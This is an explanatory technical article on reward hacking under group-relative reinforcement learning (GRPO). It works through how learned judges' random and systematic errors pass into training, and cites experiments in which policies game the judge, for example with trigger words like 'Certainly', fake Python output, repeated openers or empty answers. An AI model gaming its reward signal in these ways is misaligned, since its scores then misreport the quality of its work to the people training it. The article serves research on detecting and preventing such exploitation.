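# Reward-model bias and exploitation under group-relative reinforcement learning, and why independent evaluation is needed

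## Training a language model on the scores of a learned judge

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The standard algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training changes those probabilities. The judge is often a trained model too, called a learned judge, and it makes errors. The policy can then raise its score by producing more of whatever the judge overrates.

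### Tasks without an answer key

For some tasks, a short program can score the model's answers. When DeepSeek trained the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it checked final answers to maths problems against known solutions and ran code against test cases. It did not use learned judges for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such judges in large-scale training, and because retraining a judge takes compute and complicates the run.

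Some tasks, such as replying to a patient in distress or writing a short story, have no answer key. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies on these two tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. People could score such answers, but not as fast as training uses them. DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero, the variant it trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Developers therefore use a model instead of people to score the answers.

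The model that gives the scores is usually either a reward model or a prompted judge. A reward model is a neural network, typically a language model with a new last layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions for grading. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a prompted judge as a baseline. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate each answer from 1 to 10, and they used the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the reward.

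Their own proposal gives the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt. The judge returns $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In another variant, the judge saw the whole rubric but gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, its relative gain over ratings without a rubric was up to 31%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training directly on HealthBench's rubrics, in which some criteria have negative weights, so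 an answer loses points for meeting them. Rubrics are also useful in domains where answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in mathematics where rubrics penalise spurious reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

Researchers disagree about which kind of judge suits open-ended work. Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models fitted to preferences learn to reward length and formatting and need many comparisons. Baldo and colleagues respond that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a preference model can pick up qualities that nobody manages to list. DeepSeek has moved towards rubrics. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a language model graded general tasks against a separate rubric for each prompt. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped scalar reward models on hard-to-check tasks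 and trained the policy itself to do the grading. A rubric gives the judge a narrower question, but the judge is still a learned model and can answer it wrongly.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The data for a preference reward model are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model links such labels to scores by assuming that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

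If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The developer fits $r$ by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is large when the rejected answer outscores the preferred one.

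The labels can also come from a language model. For the helpfulness reward model of *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements, discarded pairs with too small a difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, leaving 66,000 pairs. These steps guard against position and length bias, but any other bias in the labelling model's judgements enters the data.

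The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a lemma and treat all reward functions that differ by such an $f(x)$ as equivalent. Preference data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, scores of 5 and 3 predict the same preference as scores of −45 and −47.

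The fitted network outputs a particular score level for each prompt, but the data did not determine that level. If the data compare poems with poems and code with code, then, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, they give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations average zero. This fixes one constant for the whole model but does not determine the level for each prompt.

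### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a replacement for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for this kind of training. PPO compares each answer's reward with a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. The baseline comes from a value model, a second network that is typically about as large as the policy and is trained alongside it, which takes a lot of memory and compute. The value model is also hard to train for text because it has to make a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. GRPO saves memory and compute by dropping the value model and using the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

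A step begins with sampling. For each prompt in a batch, the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the training judge, meaning the learned judge whose scores serve as the reward, gives each one a score $r_i$. From these scores the algorithm computes each answer's group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group of four answers scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation about 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, while the second gives no push either way. Adding 10 points to all four scores would not change the advantages, since subtracting the mean removes some judge errors, though not all. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called Dr.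 GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* also omits it. The advantages are then 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5.

The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

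Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as the update changes it, and the ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely answer $i$ has become. *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio token by token. When the judge scores only finished answers, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the advantage does not indicate which sentence earned the score.

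Clipping limits how far one batch can push the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and an answer with a negative advantage stops once it is 0.8 times as likely. The next batch starts from a ratio of 1, so clipping does not limit how far the policy can drift over a whole run. Clipping has no effect when the policy makes only one update per batch, as in the DeepSeekMath run, because every ratio is still exactly 1 at that point. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used $\varepsilon = 10$, a very loose bound.

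The last term, the KL penalty, limits the policy's total drift from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it in the training objective instead, so the advantage compares only the scores.

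The penalty is optional, and published runs differ a good deal on it, as they do on other settings.

| Run | Source of the reward | Answers per prompt | Divides by standard deviation | KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeekMath* | reward model | 64 | yes | coefficient 0.04 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | mostly rules | 16 | yes | coefficient 0.001 |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | prompted judge with rubric | 8 | yes | none in effect |
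| Baldo and colleagues | Bradley–Terry reward model | 16 | no | a regulariser from another lab's recipe |

DeepSeek reports for V3.2 that a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics. We can't assume the same for learned judges without further evidence, because a rule that checks a final answer does not lose accuracy in the same way when the policy drifts. The penalty coefficient alone can also be misleading. In the R1 run, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the starting model.

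After the update, the new policy generates another group of answers and the cycle repeats. The judge usually stays fixed, while the answers become less like those it was trained on.

### Score, quality and the measurement of quality

It helps to distinguish three quantities when reading the results of such a run. The first is the training judge's score, which the algorithm raises and which is known exactly. The second is external quality, or how well the answers meet the standard the training was meant to serve, such as whether a counselling reply would help the patient. Nobody can observe this directly. The third is the developer's measurement of external quality, from human raters, a benchmark or some other test, which has errors too.

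Those errors can overlap with the judge's. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the finished policies. The grading rubrics came from physicians, which helps, but an answer that this model overrates in training may well be overrated again in the evaluation. The policies trained with rubrics also improved on a multiple-choice science test, which is better evidence because it has known correct answers.

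Baldo and colleagues use an external benchmark to estimate true quality and track it alongside the reward model's score. When the reward model was the only training signal, its score kept rising through 200 steps. On the counselling benchmark, the policy peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and on the creative-writing benchmark it went from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The score from DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model also rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

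This is exploitation: a rise in the training judge's scores that comes from the judge's errors and not from better answers. Most of the literature says reward hacking, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, reward overoptimization and specification gaming among the related names. The formal version is due to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average score of a policy under the proxy, here the training judge, and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward, here external quality. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

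$$J(\pi') > J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi') < J^*(\pi)$$

Their example is a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen instead earns 0 but is worth 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are allowed, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Practically any learned judge is therefore hackable, so knowing this tells a developer little about a particular run. The developer needs to know whether training actually took the policy from such a $\pi$ to such a $\pi'$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking by its outcome, as occurring when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This definition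 is too lenient for deciding whether training worked. It excludes a run that gains quality and then loses half the gain while its scores keep rising, and a run whose scores rise while quality stays flat. Both count as exploitation in the broader sense if the judge's errors produced the rise in scores.

### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's scores can be poorly calibrated or can rank answers wrongly, and one error does not imply the other. If a score is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct, calibration means that, for example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry score needs an additional calibration step before it can be read as a probability.

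Discrimination is a judge's ability to score better answers higher. Gunjal and colleagues measured it as pairwise preference accuracy, which is how often the judge scored a practitioner-approved answer above a version they had deliberately altered. Giving the judge a rubric raised this accuracy at every judge size, with the largest gains for small judges.

When answers are either right or wrong, the usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A judge that gives every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 has an AUC of 1 but is terribly calibrated. If 40% of answers are right, a judge that scores every answer 0.4 is perfectly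 calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, which makes it useless for training. For Bradley–Terry scores, both answers in each random pair should come from the same prompt, because score levels are not comparable across prompts.

Many judges return a pass-or-fail verdict instead of a graded score, and a developer can turn a graded score into a verdict by setting a threshold. The false-positive rate is then the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 36 of 40 right answers and 15 of 60 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Its acceptance rate, the share of all answers it accepts, is 51%. Either a lenient judge or good answers could raise the acceptance rate, so that rate alone is not enough to measure leniency. Lowering the threshold makes the judge accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots this trade-off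 over all thresholds.

It is unclear how much calibration matters for GRPO. In the experiments of *R3* (2025), which trained policies on the scores of a language-model judge, GRPO generally did worse and was less stable than Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers and computes no advantages. *R3* attributes this to poorly calibrated scores making the advantages noisy or biased, but this explanation was given after the fact, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration. A judge that overscores every answer in a group by the same amount would not harm GRPO, so if miscalibration is the cause, the errors must differ between answers to the same prompt.

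## Working out which judge errors a group comparison removes

An error that raises every answer to a prompt by the same amount has no effect under GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Other errors survive the subtraction, and dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge them. To tell the cases apart, write the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as a sum of four parts:

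$$r(x,y) = a(x)\,u(x,y) + c(x) + b(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

Here $u(x,y)$ is the external quality of the answer. The scale $a(x)$ is the number of points the judge gives per unit of quality on this prompt, and the offset $c(x)$ is the amount it adds to the score of every answer to the prompt. The bias $b(x,y)$ depends on some property of the answer, such as its length or opening word, and recurs in answers that share that property. The noise $e(x,y)$ is random and averages to zero over many answers.

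### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting the group's mean from the score of answer $i$ gives

$$r_i - \bar r = a(x)\,(u_i - \bar u) + (b_i - \bar b) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

where a bar marks an average over the group. The offset has dropped out. Preference data leave one constant per prompt undetermined in a reward model's scores, and this is why that does not matter for GRPO.

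If the judge has no bias and no noise, only the first term remains. Its standard deviation is $a(x)\,s_u$, where $s_u$ is the standard deviation of the qualities in the group, so the scale cancels too:

$$A_i = \frac{a(x)\,(u_i - \bar u)}{a(x)\,s_u} = \frac{u_i - \bar u}{s_u}$$

This assumes a positive scale, since a negative one would reverse every advantage. If bias or noise is present, $a(x)$ multiplies only one of the three terms, so it no longer cancels.

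Suppose four answers have true qualities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a judge scores quality exactly except that it adds 0.5 to the first answer for its formatting. The examples here use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$, as does the training code for *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Dividing by $G$ instead would make every advantage in a group of four about 15% larger in magnitude and change nothing else.

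| Answer | True quality | Advantage without the bias | Biased score | Advantage with the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.16 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.39 | 0.4 | −1.32 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.8 | 1.02 |

Training now reinforces the worst answer. It also discourages the third answer, which is better than average and which the judge scored correctly, because the bonus raised the group mean above that answer's score. In a group of four, a bonus to one answer raises its centred score by three quarters of the bonus and lowers each of the others by a quarter of the bonus. In this group, the worst answer gets a positive advantage once the bonus exceeds 0.4.

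Adding a constant to all four scores changes nothing in either column of advantages. The same is true if all four answers have the formatting that the judge rewards, since the bonus then acts as part of $c(x)$. A bias therefore moves the policy only while some answers in a group have the favoured property and others lack it. Once every answer has it, the bias stops moving the policy, but the comparison doesn't undo the earlier change. In Baldo and colleagues' run, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". If the reward model favoured that word, the preference changed the policy earlier in the run and had almost no effect on the advantages by the end.

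The damage a bias does depends on its size relative to the scale the judge uses for quality. If the judge gives ten times as many points per unit of quality and still adds 0.5 for formatting, the first answer's advantage is −1.10, close to the correct −1.16. If it gives only a tenth as many points per unit, the advantage is 1.50, the highest possible in a group of four. The same formatting bonus can therefore be harmless on prompts where the judge separates good answers from bad ones and decisive on prompts where it barely does.

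Unlike bias, noise averages out of the numerator over many groups, but it increases the denominator by spreading out the scores. If noise spreads the scores as much as quality does, the average advantage in a large group is about 71% of what it would be without noise. The policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly and less steadily.

### How small gaps become large advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 give advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799 give the same advantages, although the gaps are a hundred times smaller. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but Plesner and colleagues use 0.000001, which is too small to matter here.

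The squared advantages add up to $G-1$ in every group whose scores are not all equal. A group of four equally good answers whose scores differ slightly therefore gets as strong a total training signal as a group with one excellent answer and three poor ones. If the judge scores four answers equally except for a bonus of 0.001 for one answer's opening word, that answer gets an advantage of 1.5, the same as it would with a bonus of 10.

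The clearest reports of this problem come from image generation, where reward models often score similar pictures almost identically. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, compare two groups of scores from CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image fits its caption. The scores in one group run from 0.360 to 0.390 in steps of 0.010, and those in the other run from 0.366 to 0.369 in steps of 0.001. Both groups get the same four advantages, although the differences in the second may be only noise.

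In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. When they trained an image generator on one reward model, the scores rose steadily while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, the pictures became oversaturated.

The division can't be the whole explanation. If a reward model prefers dark pictures, that bias remains after the subtraction, whether or not the algorithm then divides. Wang and colleagues accept this, writing that shrinking the advantages only dampens the updates. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, makes the advantages in the closely spaced CLIPScore group ten times smaller than those in the other group, so groups with no real differences count for less, but the order of the answers stays the same. Wang and colleagues instead replace scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons,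 one of several changes to the reward considered later.

### Judges that accept or reject

When a judge returns only a verdict, training treats it as a score of 1 or 0. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group. The mean score is $q$ and the sample variance is $\frac{G}{G-1}\,q(1-q)$, so an accepted answer has the advantage

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(1-q)}{G\,q}}$$

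For a group of eight, this is $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. The advantage of a rejected answer follows because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

The rarer a verdict is within the group, the more strongly each answer that receives it affects the training update. When the judge accepts only one answer, this is useful if that answer is a correct solution to a difficult problem, but harmful if the judge accepted it by mistake.

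*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the update from such a group exactly, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. Each answer has a direction in which changing the policy's weights makes that answer more likely. The update points along the average direction of the accepted answers minus the average direction of the rejected ones. Its length is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are accepted, so it is longest when the group splits evenly and zero when the judge gives every answer the same verdict.

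Bay and Yearick treat the verdicts as correct, but their algebra also holds when the verdicts are wrong. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one. The update then moves the policy away from the seven rejected answers and towards the accepted one, which gets the full advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 5%, it will accept at least one in 34% of all-wrong groups. This is one reason to audit hard prompts separately. Whether these updates do lasting harm depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. Over many groups, the updates add up if the accepted answers share a pattern, but largely cancel if they have nothing in common.

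### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the first of these cases. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The judge accepts right answers at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong answers at the false-positive rate (FPR), so these rates are also the average scores of right and wrong answers. Subtracting the mean leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the verdicts gives the expected gap in advantage:

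$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

In this formula, $q$ is the judge's acceptance rate over all the answers the policy might write to the prompt, and $J$ is Youden's index, a standard measure of a test's accuracy. This $J$ is unrelated to the average score $J(\pi)$ used earlier. Youden's index is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

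The result fits the four-part sum. Let quality be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is then $J\,u + \mathrm{FPR}$, so the false-positive rate is the offset, $J$ is the scale, and the bias term is zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also observe that the group baseline removes the false-positive rate and leaves a signal scaled by $J$.

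For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.65. If 40% of the policy's answers are right, the expected gap is 1.30. With a perfect judge it would be 2.04, so this judge preserves a little under two thirds of the signal. The formula is only approximate for small groups.

From the gap, Rad and colleagues derive how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes over training. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, its rate of change is

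$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero however noisy the judge is. If $J$ is zero, $p$ has no tendency to move, and if $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1. A judge with a $J$ of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": noise slows learning but leaves the end point alone.

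The claim about the end point holds only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, Rad and colleagues show that $p$ settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the reference model, and a lower $J$ moves this point closer to the reference model. Extra training steps do not reverse this shift.

Their experiments support the claim about direction better than the claim about the end point. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, without a KL penalty, and flipped unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. The starting model solved about 13% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with a $J$ of 0.7, 13.4% with a $J$ of 0, and almost none with a $J$ of −0.1. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

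The kind of error also mattered. Of two judges with the same $J$ of 0.3, the strict one accepted no wrong answers but rejected 70% of the right ones, and its policy reached 16.0%. The lenient one accepted every right answer but also 70% of the wrong ones, and its policy reached 14.6%. The formula suggests why. On a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, the lenient judge's many false acceptances raise $\sigma$ to 0.44, compared with 0.19 for the strict judge, so $J/\sigma$ is 0.68 for the lenient judge and 1.55 for the strict one. In groups of eight the gap is smaller, with about 0.60 for the lenient judge and 0.75 for the strict one, because the strict judge rejects all eight answers in 73% of groups and those groups produce no update.

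Plesner and colleagues tested how much random noise a run can bear. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main series they inverted the rewards of a whole group at once, with probability $p$ each time a prompt came up. Turning every $r_i$ into $1-r_i$ reverses every advantage, so the expected advantage is

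$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

This is again $J$ times the correct advantage, because both error rates equal $p$.

At noise rates up to 20%, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 89.0%, and at 30% it was 2 points below the clean run. The uncertainty is considerable because there were so few runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score in each run averaged 8 points below the clean result at 40% noise and 30 points below at 50%.

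Inverting the rewards of whole groups was the mildest form of noise tested. Inverting the rewards of individual answers at a rate of 10% lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while whole-group noise at the same rate lowered it only to 89.1%. The expected reward of each answer is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the comparison within the group. If all 16 answers in a group pass every test, inverting the whole group leaves 16 equal scores and no update. Inverting each reward separately with a probability of 10% makes at least one correct answer look wrong in 81% of such groups. If only one looks wrong, its advantage is −3.75.

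Random noise is often tolerable, but other results show that no single rate is safe for every model and set-up. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards of 40% of the questions inverted, compared with 76% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also describe runs with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The absence of clipping may have caused part of that loss.

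### Systematic errors

A learned judge's errors usually depend on more than whether the answer is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, given the answer's correctness, it is independent of the prompt and the answer, and systematic if it depends on the content of the prompt or answer. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

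To compare the two, they trained small open models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer. They built specific errors into the checker. Most runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer gets the same score. Dr. GRPO and a third variant gave similar results. The table shows the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved on the first attempt.

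| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
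| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo had not caught up by the end of training. Systematic rejections also mostly delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic.

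Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, almost every answer in a group got the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from and accuracy plateaued. The "Certainly" run ended similarly, and the arithmetic after that word was mostly sound. Accuracy collapsed in the "python" run, where the policy learned to write something that looked like Python code and then give an arbitrary number as the result.

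Youden's index doesn't predict any of these results. The checkers with a trigger word still accepted every right answer, so their true-positive rate was always 100% and $J$, which was then 1 minus the false-positive rate, could not fall below zero. By Rad and colleagues' equation, right answers should never have become rarer, but they almost disappeared in the "python" run. The run with the checker that rejected English succeeded even though its $J$ was close to zero at the start.

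A lower error rate did not guarantee a better policy either. When Egashira and colleagues let the checker accept approximate answers on only one side of the true value, it made strictly fewer errors than the two-sided version, but the policy trained with it ended up worse.

The two sets of results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the judge's errors. Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, and in their experiments this chance stays fixed throughout training. No kind of wrong answer can then earn a higher average reward than another, and when $J$ is positive, they all earn less on average than right answers. With a systematic error, the judge always accepts some kinds of wrong answer and always rejects others, and the false-positive rate is an average over both. Training shifts the policy towards the wrong answers that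 the judge accepts, which raises the false-positive rate, so a rate measured on the starting policy soon becomes out of date.

Subtracting the group mean gives answers with a given pattern a positive advantage, on average, if the judge accepts them more often than the group as a whole. The policies in these experiments initially solved about 20% of the problems, so a pattern that the checker always accepted had an acceptance rate far above average.

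This also explains the results when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error less reliable. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it. Plausibly, as the policy got more problems right, the group's average acceptance rate rose above the rate at which the trigger worked.

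It is harder to explain why one accepted pattern leads to a plateau and another to collapse. Egashira and colleagues' explanation uses two measurements on the starting policy: how common the pattern is, and the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a perfect judge, which they call its conditional advantage. They tested this with about 60 three-word phrases, training one policy for each.

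The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting policy's answers, and those answers were worse than average. Rewarding it taught the policy to repeat the prompt without solving the problem, and accuracy fell to 2%. "To the result" was about as common but appeared in better answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" appeared in worse answers but was rare, at 5.9%. The policy stopped using it, and accuracy reached 89%.

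Rad and colleagues' theory may explain why the starting frequency matters. They prove that when several kinds of right answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start tends to take over. If the judge accepts a wrong pattern as readily as it accepts right answers, the same mathematics would favour the wrong pattern whenever it starts out more common. Nobody has worked this out properly, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory for errors that depend on the answer as the largest gap in the field.

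A policy cannot always exploit a systematic error. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, most runs were only delayed, because the policy had difficulty targeting that length.

These errors are built in and the task is simple, so learned judges may not cause the same problems. Plesner and colleagues ran two training runs in which a language model judge predicted the unit test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, close to the clean run's 90.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct answers they saw, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. There was only one run per judge, and each judge scored a different policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi report a more direct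 case from another study, in which 5 of 10 runs against an accept/reject judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

### Whether errors average out within a group

One wrong verdict hardly moves the average of a group of eight answers, but this protection depends on the errors in the group being independent of one another. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested whether they are, using 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model wrote to mathematics problems. The errors on two answers in the same group had a correlation of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56).

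A standard formula from survey sampling converts the correlation $\rho$ into an effective sample size, which is the number of independent errors that would average out equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{G}{1 + (G-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.70$$

Averaging eight answers therefore helps about as much as averaging two independent ones. Larger groups hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.89 here. With 64 answers, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be 1.86.

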